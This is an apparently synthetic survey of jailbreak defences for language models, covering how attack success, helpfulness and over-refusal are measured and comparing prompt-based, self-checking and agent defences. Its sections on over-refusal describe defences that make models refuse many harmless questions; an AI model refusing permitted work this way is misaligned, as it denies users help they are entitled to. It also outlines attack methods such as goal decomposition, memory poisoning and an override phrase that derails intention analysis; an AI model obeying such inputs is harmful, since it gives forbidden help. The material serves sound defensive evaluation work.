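# Choosing a jailbreak defence for a language model under a given safety budget

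## Measuring attack success, helpfulness and the safety budget

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime or a weapon. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its safety rules forbid. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early formal description in *Jailbroken*. The attacker has a prompt P that the model was trained to refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′ in the hope of getting an answer that is on topic for P. They attribute the weakness partly to competing objectives. Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to stay within safety rules, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict.

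A defence is any measure that lowers jailbreak success, whether inside the model or around it. A filter that stops a would-be poisoner may also stop a nurse with a question about overdoses, and a second model that checks every answer takes time and memory. A defence's utility loss is the fall in some named measure of helpfulness, and its inference overhead is the extra computing, memory or delay per request. A provider's safety budget is the most of both that it will accept in return for safety, and choosing a defence means getting as much protection as possible within that budget. This requires measuring protection, utility loss and overhead, and the measurements are less certain than they look in a results table.

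### Where a defence can act

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences into six stages, from the model's training to the finished answer.

| Stage | What happens there | What the defender must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer cleans the training data or trains the model further to refuse | The model's weights |
| Input guard | A filter reads the prompt and can block it | Only the traffic around the model |
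| Input modification | A program rewrites the prompt or adds text to it, such as a safety reminder | The prompt |
| Intervention during generation | A program inspects the model's internals or steers its choice of words as it writes | The model's internals or its word probabilities |
| Output revision | A second model, usually, checks the draft answer and edits or rejects it | Only the traffic around the model |
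| Output guard | A filter reads the prompt and answer together and can block the answer | Only the traffic around the model |

The input and output filters are mostly guard models, which are separate classifiers that check the prompt, the answer or both. Some, such as the open model WildGuard, can serve as either filter.

The right-hand column concerns deployer access, meaning what the defending party can change. A firm that rents a model through another company's interface can write prompts and add filters, but usually not much else. A firm that runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download) on its own machines can also retrain it or alter its activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model. Luo and Han tested only input guards, input modification and output guards, because these need neither the weights nor the computing power for retraining.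 Even these defences assume a fair amount. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumption as full control over the deployment environment, often along with a labelled collection of safe and adversarial prompts. A small company may well have that control without having such a collection.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. Wei and colleagues gave their attacker only a chat window, with no view of the weights or training data and no ability to edit the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the message history. Researchers call this black-box access. Luo and Han narrow it further, to attacks that succeed with a single message. An attacker with black-box access can still develop a prompt on an open model and then use it on the closed one. Some attackers also know which defence they face and design around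 it, which is called an adaptive attack. When a developer releases the weights, the attacker has everything the deployer has and can run the model without the filters.

Access can also differ between users. A trust tier is a group of users who get stricter or looser safeguards depending on what the provider knows about them. Luo and Han left the most advanced commercial models out of their tests partly because providers may apply heavier filters to accounts flagged for repeated violations, so two runs of the same experiment could meet different defences. An attack success figure for such a service therefore depends on the type of account as well as the model.

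### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains the forbidden help, under a stated number of attempts and a stated judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) points out that the rate counts goals, not attacks, so the name is slightly misleading. A goal is a base request, such as one for a phishing website, and a tester may try it once or four hundred times before recording a yes or no.

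To see how much leeway this leaves, suppose a tester has five harmful goals and two variants of an attack, and tries each variant three times on each goal.

| Goal (invented) | Successes with variant A | Successes with variant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the same model, the attack success rate ranges from 20% to 80% depending on the attack variant and how successes are counted. Averaged over attempts, variant A succeeds in 4 of 15 (27%) and variant B in 3 of 15 (20%). If a goal counts as broken when any of the three attempts works, the rates are 40% for A and 60% for B, which reverses their order. If a goal counts as broken when any attempt with either variant works, the rate is 80%.

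Luo and Han deal with this by fixing a query budget, the number of attempts an attacker may make per goal, and spreading it over variants and repetitions:

ASR = (goals with at least one success within the query budget) ÷ (all goals)

An attack with many variants then gets fewer repetitions of each. Their control runs, in which they sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, show the effect of the budget alone. On Vicuna, an older open chat model, the plain requests succeeded for 58% of goals with 5 attempts, 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose only from 7% to 11% over the same range of budgets. An ASR for a weakly trained model therefore means very little without its query budget.

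Some published comparisons give one attack more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which an attack called Generation Exploitation reached an ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B-chat, against 0.31 for GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt. Generation Exploitation was credited with a success if any of 392 sampled answers to a goal succeeded, while GCG was scored on one answer per goal. They also tested unmodified requests on the smaller Llama 2 7B, for which an earlier study had reported a baseline ASR of 0.31 with one answer per request. When they sampled 50 answers per request at a high randomness setting, the ASR rose to 0.83, close to the 0.88 of the best jailbreak in that earlier study. The judges were not identical, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 is not meaningful, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage probably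 came from repeated sampling.

ASR also depends on which requests are tested. In the same earlier study, the 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests filed under political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. Answering such requests raises a model's ASR even when the answers do nothing wrong. The judge, now usually another language model, also introduces errors.

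Luo and Han summarise a defence by its average percentage reduction in ASR, which is a relative figure. A 90% reduction leaves an ASR of 10% on a model that started at 100%, and 4% on one that started at 40%. A provider with an absolute limit on ASR has to convert the reduction back into the ASR that remains.

### Win rates and task accuracy

The most common single measure of helpfulness in this literature is the win rate, which records how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's answer on ordinary instructions. The standard test is AlpacaEval, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). The tested model and a reference model (then GPT-4 Turbo) each answer the same 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demo. A judge model gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win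 rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself scores 50%.

The judges in the early version were biased towards long answers. One GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's preferences, in which the log-odds of a win are the sum of terms for the models, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimated win rate for answers of equal length. After the correction, the same two prompts gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

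The corrected score still deserves some suspicion. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a "null model", which gave the same irrelevant text in reply to every instruction, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. That text was designed to fool the judge, which ordinary defences don't do, so the result is a reason to be cautious about the judge but not to abandon the measure. Win rates also depend on which model is the judge. Luo and Han used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so their figures are not comparable with leaderboard figures from a GPT-4 judge. They also report utility loss as a percentage of the original win rate. When the guard model LlamaGuard checked GPT-4o's answers, GPT-4o's win rate fell from 80.2% to 76.4%, which is a drop of 3.8 percentage points and a relative loss of about 4.7%.

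Task accuracy avoids judges of taste by using questions with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues used three such benchmarks to look for damage from defences:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions that call for reasoning. They took the health, law and mathematics parts.
- GSM8K has mathematical word problems that need several steps.
- IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can verify. A strict score demands exact compliance and a loose one forgives small slips of format.

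A defence can refuse many ordinary questions while barely changing these scores, so a provider who checks only accuracy could miss the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that a language model finds improbable, on the theory that many attacks contain gibberish. On Llama-3.1-8B, the filter left GSM8K accuracy at 0.81 and all three MMLU-Pro scores unchanged, and lowered IFEval by about one point. But on ordinary questions from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations, it raised full refusals from 1.6% to 42.9%. It refused more than 40% of these questions on all six models. The filter's language model may assign lower probability to short, casual messages than to tidy exam questions.

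The measured loss of helpfulness also depends on the subject tested. With LlamaGuard in place, the same Llama model kept its GSM8K score, but its accuracy on law questions fell from 0.31 to 0.09.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request or answering only part of it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the older of the two standard tests for it, has 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten types, that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. Examples include "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and questions about how to kill weeds, what armed robbery is and how to build a weapon in Minecraft. The test also has 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly editing the safe ones, to catch models that score well by answering everything.

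People sorted the answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. In a partial refusal, the model might criticise the user for wanting to kill time at the airport but then suggest a bookshop. Counting partial refusals changes the results considerably. With its default system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%, so full refusals fell by well over half and partial refusals by about a quarter. XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however wrong or useless, so it will not detect a defence that makes a model's answers worse without making it refuse.

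XSTest is also small and, for newer models, easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, found that Llama-3-70B already answered nearly all of XSTest's 250 questions properly. They automatically generated a much larger replacement. Mixtral 8x7B, a lightly restricted model, wrote toxic requests in ten categories and then rewrote each into five milder ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. It also has 600 toxic prompts as a control.

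OR-Bench's scale brings some wrong labels. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the candidates were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be toxic after it. That is over 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the whole hard subset holds. The figure is an upper estimate, because the true share of toxic candidates was below a tenth. But mislabelled prompts would collect in the hard subset, since it is made of prompts that good models refused. *DDOR* (2026) found a question there about how to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. OR-Bench marks a model down for refusing it, even though refusing is right. Small differences on the hard subset therefore mean little.

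Even so, OR-Bench seems to be the better guide to current models. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared OR-Bench and XSTest with a newly generated over-refusal test. OR-Bench ranked models much as the new test did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.596. XSTest's ranking had no clear relation to the new test's, with a Kendall correlation of −0.163 but a second rank correlation of 0.327. Both OR-Bench and XSTest use isolated questions, but problems often build up over a conversation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) added a benchmark of multi-turn scenarios to catch models that lose track of a harmless context.

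Detecting refusals also requires a different judge from the one used for attacks. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a guard model such as LlamaGuard-3 checks whether a text is safe, and a refusal to tell someone where to buy a soft drink is safe text. The paper therefore identifies refusals by matching typical refusal phrases. This method is crude, but Cui and colleagues found that its results were within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's on one model and 1.2 on another.

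A defence can score well on win rate but badly on over-refusal, or the reverse. Luo and Han applied two set-ups to GPT-5.4-mini. The heavier one had input and output filters and a safety reminder in the prompt, and the lighter one had two input filters.

| Set-up on GPT-5.4-mini | Relative change in AlpacaEval win rate | Safe XSTest questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 0% |
| Heavier stack | +1.4% | 7.6% |
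| Two input filters | −6.3% | 1.2% |

The heavier stack scores better on AlpacaEval, and the lighter one scores better on XSTest. Luo and Han think the heavier stack's extra rejections fall on extreme cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card, and do not affect ordinary users. That may be true for a general assistant, but a service for novelists would want to look at the rejected questions before relying on it.

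### Does safety have to cost helpfulness?

Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between how often a model rejects toxic prompts and how often it rejects safe ones. *SSP-Bench* reports 0.836 for a similar pair of measures. These figures suggest that models become safer mostly by refusing more prompts, whether toxic or safe.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models. This can be reconciled with Cui and colleagues' result because the two studies defined safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted a model as safe on a toxic prompt when it refused, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted it as safe when its output was harmless, which a model can achieve without refusing. A general tendency to refuse is therefore measured on both sides of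 Cui and colleagues' comparison, but only on the over-refusal side of Al Hasan and Biswas's. The studies also used different models and a different form of correlation. The sensible reading is that refusal is a blunt way to make a model safe and that some models are safe by better means.

Five of their models, tested on OR-Bench, show the spread:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
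| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B beats Llama-3-8B on both columns, so Llama-3-8B is the worse choice for anyone who cares only about these two measures. Airavata, a model for Hindi, is worse still. The remaining models, DeepSeek, Qwen and Falcon, form the frontier, which is the set of options that no other available option beats on both measures. The test used toxic prompts without jailbreaks, so the right-hand column is not an ASR. Al Hasan and Biswas also warn that the harmful-compliance figures shifted a good deal when they changed the judge, while the over-refusal figures held steady.

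### Choosing under a budget

With defences in place of models, the choice becomes a constrained optimisation. Write d for a defence, and let L(d) be its utility loss, T(d) the delay it adds and M(d) the extra memory it needs. A provider with a fixed safety budget solves

minimise ASR(d), subject to L(d) ≤ L\*, T(d) ≤ T\* and M(d) ≤ M\*

where the starred values are the limits. A provider that starts from the risk it can tolerate turns the problem round, with C(d) for whatever combination of costs it cares about and A\* for the highest ASR it will allow:

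minimise C(d), subject to ASR(d) ≤ A\*

Luo and Han roughly follow the first approach. They measure memory by the total parameter count of the added models and delay by the change in average response time. They then discard any defence that exceeds the limits and choose from the rest by priority. The three defences below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Invented defence | ASR | Win rate lost | Added delay | Added memory |
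|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 points | 0 s | 0 GB |
| A: safety reminder in the prompt | 40% | 1 point | 0 s | 0 GB |
| B: guard model on the answers | 12% | 4 points | 0.4 s | 16 GB |
| C: the model checks its own answers | 20% | 9 points | 1.5 s | 0 GB |

On ASR and win rate alone, B beats C, and the frontier runs from no defence through A to B. Two providers might each have 20 GB of spare memory and accept up to half a second of delay. If one will give up at most 2 points of win rate, it has to choose A, which leaves 40% of goals open to attack. If the other will give up 5 points, it can choose B, which leaves 12% open. A third provider that has no memory for a second model but can tolerate long delays cannot use B, so C is its best choice. Whether a defence is on the frontier therefore depends on which requirements, such as memory and delay, are counted alongside ASR and win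 rate.

Many real defences are adjustable. For example, a guard model gives a score, and the provider sets the score at which it blocks. Each setting is an operating point with its own ASR and over-refusal, so B should be several points rather than one.

If the provider instead sets an ASR limit of 15%, B is the only hypothetical defence that stays under it. No option in the table gets ASR under 10%, so a provider with a 10% limit has to find a better defence, restrict who may use the model or withhold it.

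*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two ways to gain safety. Better technology moves the frontier, so the same loss of usefulness yields more safety. A larger budget allows a greater loss of usefulness. For the provider stuck with defence A, engineers could improve the guard model until it lowered win rate by 2 points instead of 4, or management could agree to lose 4 points. Either change would cut ASR from 40% to 12%, but they involve very different work and require persuading different people.

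This picture assumes a developer who chooses the measures that give the most safety for its budget, and the essay gives equal attention to when that assumption fails. The assumption fits a developer who shares the safety advocate's aims but is in a race, or one who concedes a fixed amount to safety-minded staff and lets them choose how to spend it. It fits badly when the pressure comes from regulators, governments, the public or poorly informed employees. The developer then has reason to choose measures that satisfy those groups, so a measure's chances of adoption depend on whether outsiders can understand and verify it, and on who happens to like it. In that case, more willingness to spend on safety can go into measures that do little.

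A legal ceiling on risk would in principle restore efficient choices, because the developer could meet it in the cheapest way. According to the essay, which is about far larger dangers than jailbreaks, such a rule is unlikely and the risk assessments behind it would probably be inaccurate. A ceiling on ASR could have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the invented test of five goals above, a provider under a 25% limit could pass by reporting the 23% average over all 30 attempts, even though attacks succeeded on four of the five goals.

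## Prompt-based and self-checking defences on small open models

A company that runs a small open model on one or two graphics cards can rarely afford to retrain it. The cheapest defences add text to the prompt, alter the user's message, or have the model itself check requests and answers, all without changing the model. Nearly all of them would also work on a rented model.

### How the defences work

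Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a retired thief and explain in that role how to steal a parked car. A self-reminder puts a short safety instruction before and after this message, so the model reads the instruction last. The in-context defence (ICD) inserts a made-up exchange in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and relies on the model's tendency to continue a pattern. Each defence adds roughly 40 to 50 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and needs no second call to the model.

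Small differences in the wording of a system prompt can matter a good deal. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested two short system prompts against six jailbreaks. The role prompt described the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, and the task prompt described its task as giving safe responses. On Qwen3-8B, the share of safe answers rose from 75.6% to 98.8% with the role prompt and to 93.1% with the task prompt. Adding three example exchanges usually weakened the task prompt. On Qwen-7B, three harmless questions and answers lowered the share from 96.5% to 75.3%. Wang and colleagues think that examples reinforce a role but draw the model's attention away from a task. With the role prompt, however, harmless examples added less than a point on average for the four ordinary models across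 the study's four benchmarks, and took about six points off Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode.

Goal prioritisation uses a longer prompt that tells the model to put safety above helpfulness and to write down whether a request breaks the rules before answering it. The prompt also includes worked examples. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported that this method cut ChatGPT's attack success rate (ASR) from 66.4% to 3.6%.

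*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) describes intention analysis, a defence that uses two calls. In the first, the model states the essential intention behind the message, which for the thief's script should be something like "learn to steal a car". The second call contains the original message, that stated intention and an instruction to respond within the safety rules. A version that uses less compute does both steps in one call. The defence can fail because the model reads the jailbreak while it carries out the analysis. In an example from *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), the user tells the model to disregard all earlier directives, and the model drops the analysis along with them. Self-Defend is a similar method in which the model checks the request for harm before answering.

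In a paraphrasing defence, a language model rewrites the user's message, and the protected model answers the rewritten version. Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording, which rewriting destroys. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), paraphrasing cut an attack's success on the model Guanaco-7B from 96% to 33%. Without any attack, the model answered 31% of the harmful requests, so paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect but did not stop the model from answering requests it would have answered anyway. Retokenisation, a milder alteration from the same paper, breaks words into unusual fragments without changing the text.

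SmoothLLM also disturbs the wording, but does it at random and takes a vote:

1. A program makes N copies of the prompt and changes a fraction q of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A checker marks each answer as jailbroken or safe, and the program returns an answer from the larger group.

If the attack survives in each copy with probability a, independently of the others, then for an odd N

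P(most copies are jailbroken) = Σ C(N, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k > N/2

With five copies and a = 0.3, this comes to 16%. With a = 0.7, it comes to 84%, so the vote makes things worse. The method therefore helps where a few typos usually break the attack, such as when a string of gibberish is added to a request. The thief's script would still make sense with a tenth of its letters wrong.

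Self-examination checks the model's output. After the model writes an answer, the program sends it back to the model, asks whether it is harmful, and withholds it if the reply is yes.

Perplexity filtering needs no judgement from the main model. A second language model, often a small one such as GPT-2, measures how improbable the prompt's n tokens are:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

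The perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. *SafeAligner* (2024) sets this threshold to the highest perplexity found in a set of harmful queries, so the filter lets through every query in that set and blocks only prompts with higher perplexity.

### What ordinary users lose

In 2025, Mai, Hong and colleagues published *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, an early broad measurement of the side effects of jailbreak defences. They tested seven defences on seven models, five small open ones and two from OpenAI. They used 570 exam questions, about 3,000 jailbreak prompts made with six attacks, and 500 prompts that sound more dangerous than they are.

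Self-Reminder gave the most protection of the prompt-based defences, lowering ASR by an average of 16 percentage points. On GPT-3.5 it cut the success rate of AutoDAN-HGA, an attack that evolves fluent jailbreak prompts, from 96% to 16%, but raised false refusals from 8% to 38%. That trade-off might be acceptable on GPT-3.5, but using Self-Reminder on Llama 3 would be a terrible one. None of the six attacks succeeded more than 5% of the time on the undefended Llama 3, so the reminder could prevent very few attacks, and it still raised false refusals from 19% to 76%.

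ICD did worse on Llama 2, where exam accuracy dropped from 31% to 3% and false refusals reached 91%. Mai and colleagues read the answers and found that the model was refusing the harmful request in the defence's own example and ignoring the user's question. A provider could catch this by reading twenty transcripts.

Defences do not always reduce ordinary performance. GPT-4's exam accuracy rose from 77% to 82% with Self-Reminder, possibly because it reasoned at greater length. Some apparent losses also have little to do with ability, because the exam counted an answer as wrong if it ignored the required format. Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 18%, but 50% after safety training that incidentally taught it to use the format.

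The 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues covers more defences and more kinds of drawback. They ran 11 defences on six small open models and used GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers as compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. They tested safety with XSTest's unsafe prompts, and over-refusal with its safe prompts and the Open Assistant questions. Their text swaps the sizes of XSTest's two halves, but the percentages fit the original 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. The figures below cover only full refusals because the partial refusals are harder to trust. For retokenisation on Phi-3.5-mini, the table lists 40.2% full and 70.9% partial refusals of the same questions, which cannot both be right if the categories are separate.

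| Defence on Mistral-7B | Unsafe prompts accepted | Safe XSTest prompts fully refused | GSM8K accuracy | Time per answer, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 11.6% | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Self-Reminder | 27.8% | 0.8% | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| ICD | 35.0% | 2.4% | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| Goal prioritisation | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| Intention analysis | 14.0% | 5.2% | 0.01 | 0.8 |
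| Paraphrasing | 31.2% | 1.2% | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 2.4% | 0.44 | 6.1 |
| Self-examination | 25.6% | 4.8% | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 0.01 | 1.1 |

Self-Defend cut Mistral's acceptance of unsafe prompts from 28% to 1%, but raised full refusals of safe ones from 0.4% to 80.8%. Refusing every prompt would be only slightly safer and would take no compute. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same defence caused a much smaller rise in full refusals, from 4.8% to 17.2%, and cut unsafe acceptance from 7.5% to 1.5%. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 0.81, but accuracy on health questions fell from 0.53 to 0.14.

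Goal prioritisation shows the opposite pattern. On Mistral it looks like the best compromise in the table, although accuracy on health questions fell from 0.42 to 0.16. On Llama it made both accuracy and safety worse, cutting GSM8K accuracy from 0.81 to 0.08 and raising unsafe acceptance from 7.5% to 25.6%. Such a large drop in accuracy is probably partly due to format, as with Mai and colleagues' exam. The prompt makes the model write in an unusual layout, and a scoring program may not find the answer in it. An application that parses the model's output would have the same problem.

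The defences add different kinds of overhead. SmoothLLM made Llama take six times as long to answer and use six times the energy, because the model writes a full answer to every copy of the prompt. Self-examination raised Qwen2-7B's input from 51 to 449 tokens per question but hardly changed the delay, since models read much faster than they write. Goal prioritisation made Llama's average input twelve times as long. A company with its own hardware might not notice the longer input, but one that pays a host by the token would pay more.

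Some defences, such as Self-Reminder and ICD in the table, shortened the average wait because the model wrote shorter answers. A provider should check whether those answers leave anything out.

### Is a perplexity filter a sensible default?

Zhang and colleagues' own results make it hard to accept their recommendation of simple rule-based checks, such as the perplexity filter, for general-purpose assistants with heavy traffic. They recommend these checks because they do little harm to accuracy and add little overhead. But the filter lowered unsafe acceptance on Llama only from 7.5% to 7.0%, a difference of one prompt out of 200, and its largest drop on any model was 3.5 points, on Phi. It also refused more than 40% of ordinary Open Assistant questions, so a general assistant would be better off with no defence.

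The low cost is also doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the refusal figures. Both were measured on Open Assistant questions, and a filter that blocks two in five of them before they reach the model should shorten the average output. But the average output grew by 8% to 10%. Perhaps the averages leave out the blocked questions, or the two tests used different runs.

The choice of threshold probably explains much of the over-refusal. Mai and colleagues used a threshold of 1,000, with perplexities calculated by Llama-2-7B. On all seven models, exam accuracy, false refusals and the success of all six attacks were the same to two decimal places with or without the filter. Their attacks used readable text, as most current jailbreaks do. This threshold blocked no ordinary users, while a stricter one blocked a large share of them, and neither offered much protection. A setting in between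 might stop gibberish suffixes without blocking too many ordinary users, but a provider should first check whether its model is vulnerable to such suffixes.

A larger problem with the safety test is that XSTest's unsafe prompts contain no jailbreaks, so it measures how a defence changes the model's response to plain unsafe requests. Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM were built to handle strange strings, and the test contained none, so their poor scores are weak evidence of how well they do that. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't support the advice to use SmoothLLM in adversarial settings, though that advice may be sound.

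### Nine jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test in September, as part of a survey of jailbreaks in AI agents. They built an agent with tools and a memory, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write its final answers, and tested 16 defences against nine attacks on 50 harmful goals. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, with manual checks, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave meaningful help. They also ran XSTest, counting partial refusals as over-refusals and measuring utility as the average of a judge's scores for relevance, quality and helpfulness on the safe questions.

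| Defence | Plain XSTest requests: ASR | Nine jailbreaks: average ASR | Most successful single attack | Over-refusal | Utility | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 34.0% | 76% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 13.6 s |
| Paraphrasing | 6.5% | 0.7% | 2% | 33.2% | 47.0% | 41.5 s |
| Intention analysis | 0.5% | 4.2% | 16% | 32.4% | 69.2% | 15.7 s |
| SafeProbing | 2.0% | 5.1% | 18% | 6.4% | 74.6% | 15.5 s |
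| Goal prioritisation | 0.0% | 6.2% | 14% | 17.6% | 63.2% | 14.3 s |
| Self-Reminder | 2.0% | 6.4% | 20% | 22.0% | 75.3% | 14.7 s |
| Self-Eval | 3.5% | 17.8% | 44% | 5.2% | 77.5% | 14.4 s |
| SmoothLLM | 8.0% | 20.0% | 60% | 10.0% | 66.6% | 59.3 s |
| ICD | 2.0% | 20.2% | 66% | 7.2% | 76.5% | 13.3 s |

Paraphrasing was nearly perfect against jailbreaks and was the strongest defence in the table. On plain requests it made the model less safe, both in this study and in Zhang and colleagues', where unsafe acceptance on Llama rose from 7.5% to 31.5%, so a reader who looked only at the plain-request results would reject it. Both effects make sense if a rewrite strips out the attack and also softens the wording of a blunt request.

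Paraphrasing is still a poor choice for most services. The model fully or partly refused a third of safe questions, utility fell by 29 points, and responses took three times as long. The slowdown is proportionally greater for a simple chatbot, because about 8.6 seconds of every response went on the agent's choice of tools. The time spent on the final answer alone rose from 4.3 to 32 seconds. Some of the protection may also come from damage to the answers, since their quality score halved and a muddled answer about explosives counts as a failed attack. Paraphrasing might suit an overnight batch job in which some mangled answers do no harm.

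Self-Reminder adds almost no overhead, and the final answer took slightly less time with it than without it. It cut the average ASR to about a fifth of its original level but nearly tripled over-refusal. Utility barely changed, perhaps because many refusals were partial and still contained something useful. Self-Reminder is the natural first defence to try for a company that can change only the prompt.

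SafeProbing checks for signs of danger while the model is generating its answer. It had a lower average ASR than Self-Reminder and less over-refusal than the undefended model, and it added about two seconds. On these numbers, it is the best choice for a chat service with a small safety budget. But methods of this kind commonly need the model's word probabilities or internal activations, which a customer of a hosted model may not get. SafeProbing's advantage may also not hold on other models. On Qwen3.5-4B, both defences reduced the ASR on plain requests to 1%, but SafeProbing doubled the response time to 141 seconds, while Self-Reminder shortened it slightly and raised utility from 76% to 82%.

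The averages understate the risk under every defence, because an attacker can try more than one method. If a success with any of the nine attacks counts, the ASR is at least that of the best single attack, which is 18% for SafeProbing and 20% for Self-Reminder. For paraphrasing, the combined ASR is between 2% and 6%, because only three attacks succeeded, each on one goal. None of these figures covers attackers who redesign their prompts to get past the defence.

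SmoothLLM's 20% reflects no improvement against GCG, the suffix attack it suits best, because GCG already had a success rate of 0% on the undefended model. SmoothLLM's typos did little against CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code and still succeeded 60% of the time. Using SmoothLLM on this model would add 46 seconds to guard against an attack that already fails without it.

The two studies report conflicting results for goal prioritisation. Using the same unsafe XSTest prompts and versions of the same Llama model, Zhang and colleagues found that it raised acceptance to 25.6%, while Mia and colleagues found no successes. Part of the gap arises because one study counted any failure to refuse and the other counted meaningful help. Differences in prompt templates and settings may well explain more. Knowing which defence is used is therefore not enough to predict how it will perform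 on a particular installation.

Mia and colleagues also combine their measures into an overall ranking, in which Self-Eval, a self-checking defence, comes first on Llama and no defence at all comes second. That ranking uses the XSTest results and leaves out the nine jailbreaks. Self-Eval let through slightly more plain harmful requests than the undefended model, and more than three times as many jailbreaks as SafeProbing. It earned first place by being quick and helpful. (Prompt Guard, a guard model, stopped every attack in the study by rejecting every safe question too, which conflicts with other tests of it.)

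### Self-checks inside an agent

Unlike a chatbot, which usually produces only an answer, an agent plans, searches, calls tools and stores notes before it answers, and any of those steps can do damage. Mia and colleagues tested this with harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and three attacks. TRACE breaks a harmful goal into innocent-looking subtasks. MINJA plants false records in the agent's memory through ordinary queries, so that the agent retrieves them later. AgenticRed evolves jailbreak prompts automatically.

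| Attack and defence on the Llama agent | ASR of the final answer | Unsafe intermediate step | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, no defence | 11.5% | 91.5% (planning) | 122 s |
| TRACE, Self-Eval | 0% | 93.6% (planning) | 503 s |
| MINJA, no defence | 17.3% | 93.2% (memory) | 33 s |
| MINJA, Self-Eval | 0% | 95.7% (memory) | 104 s |
| AgenticRed, no defence | 25.0% | 35.1% (planning) | 338 s |
| AgenticRed, Self-Eval | 0% | 26.1% (planning) | 573 s |

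The agent with Self-Eval gave no unsafe final answers, but under TRACE and MINJA its planning or memory was unsafe in over 90% of cases, and the delay rose three- to fourfold. Under AgenticRed, its planning was unsafe in 26% of cases and the delay was 1.7 times as long. Final answers were just as misleading for the undefended agent under TRACE. The attack raised unsafe planning from 26% to 91% of cases, but the ASR was 11.5%, lower than the 13.5% without an attack, so a tester who looked only at answers would conclude that TRACE has no effect.

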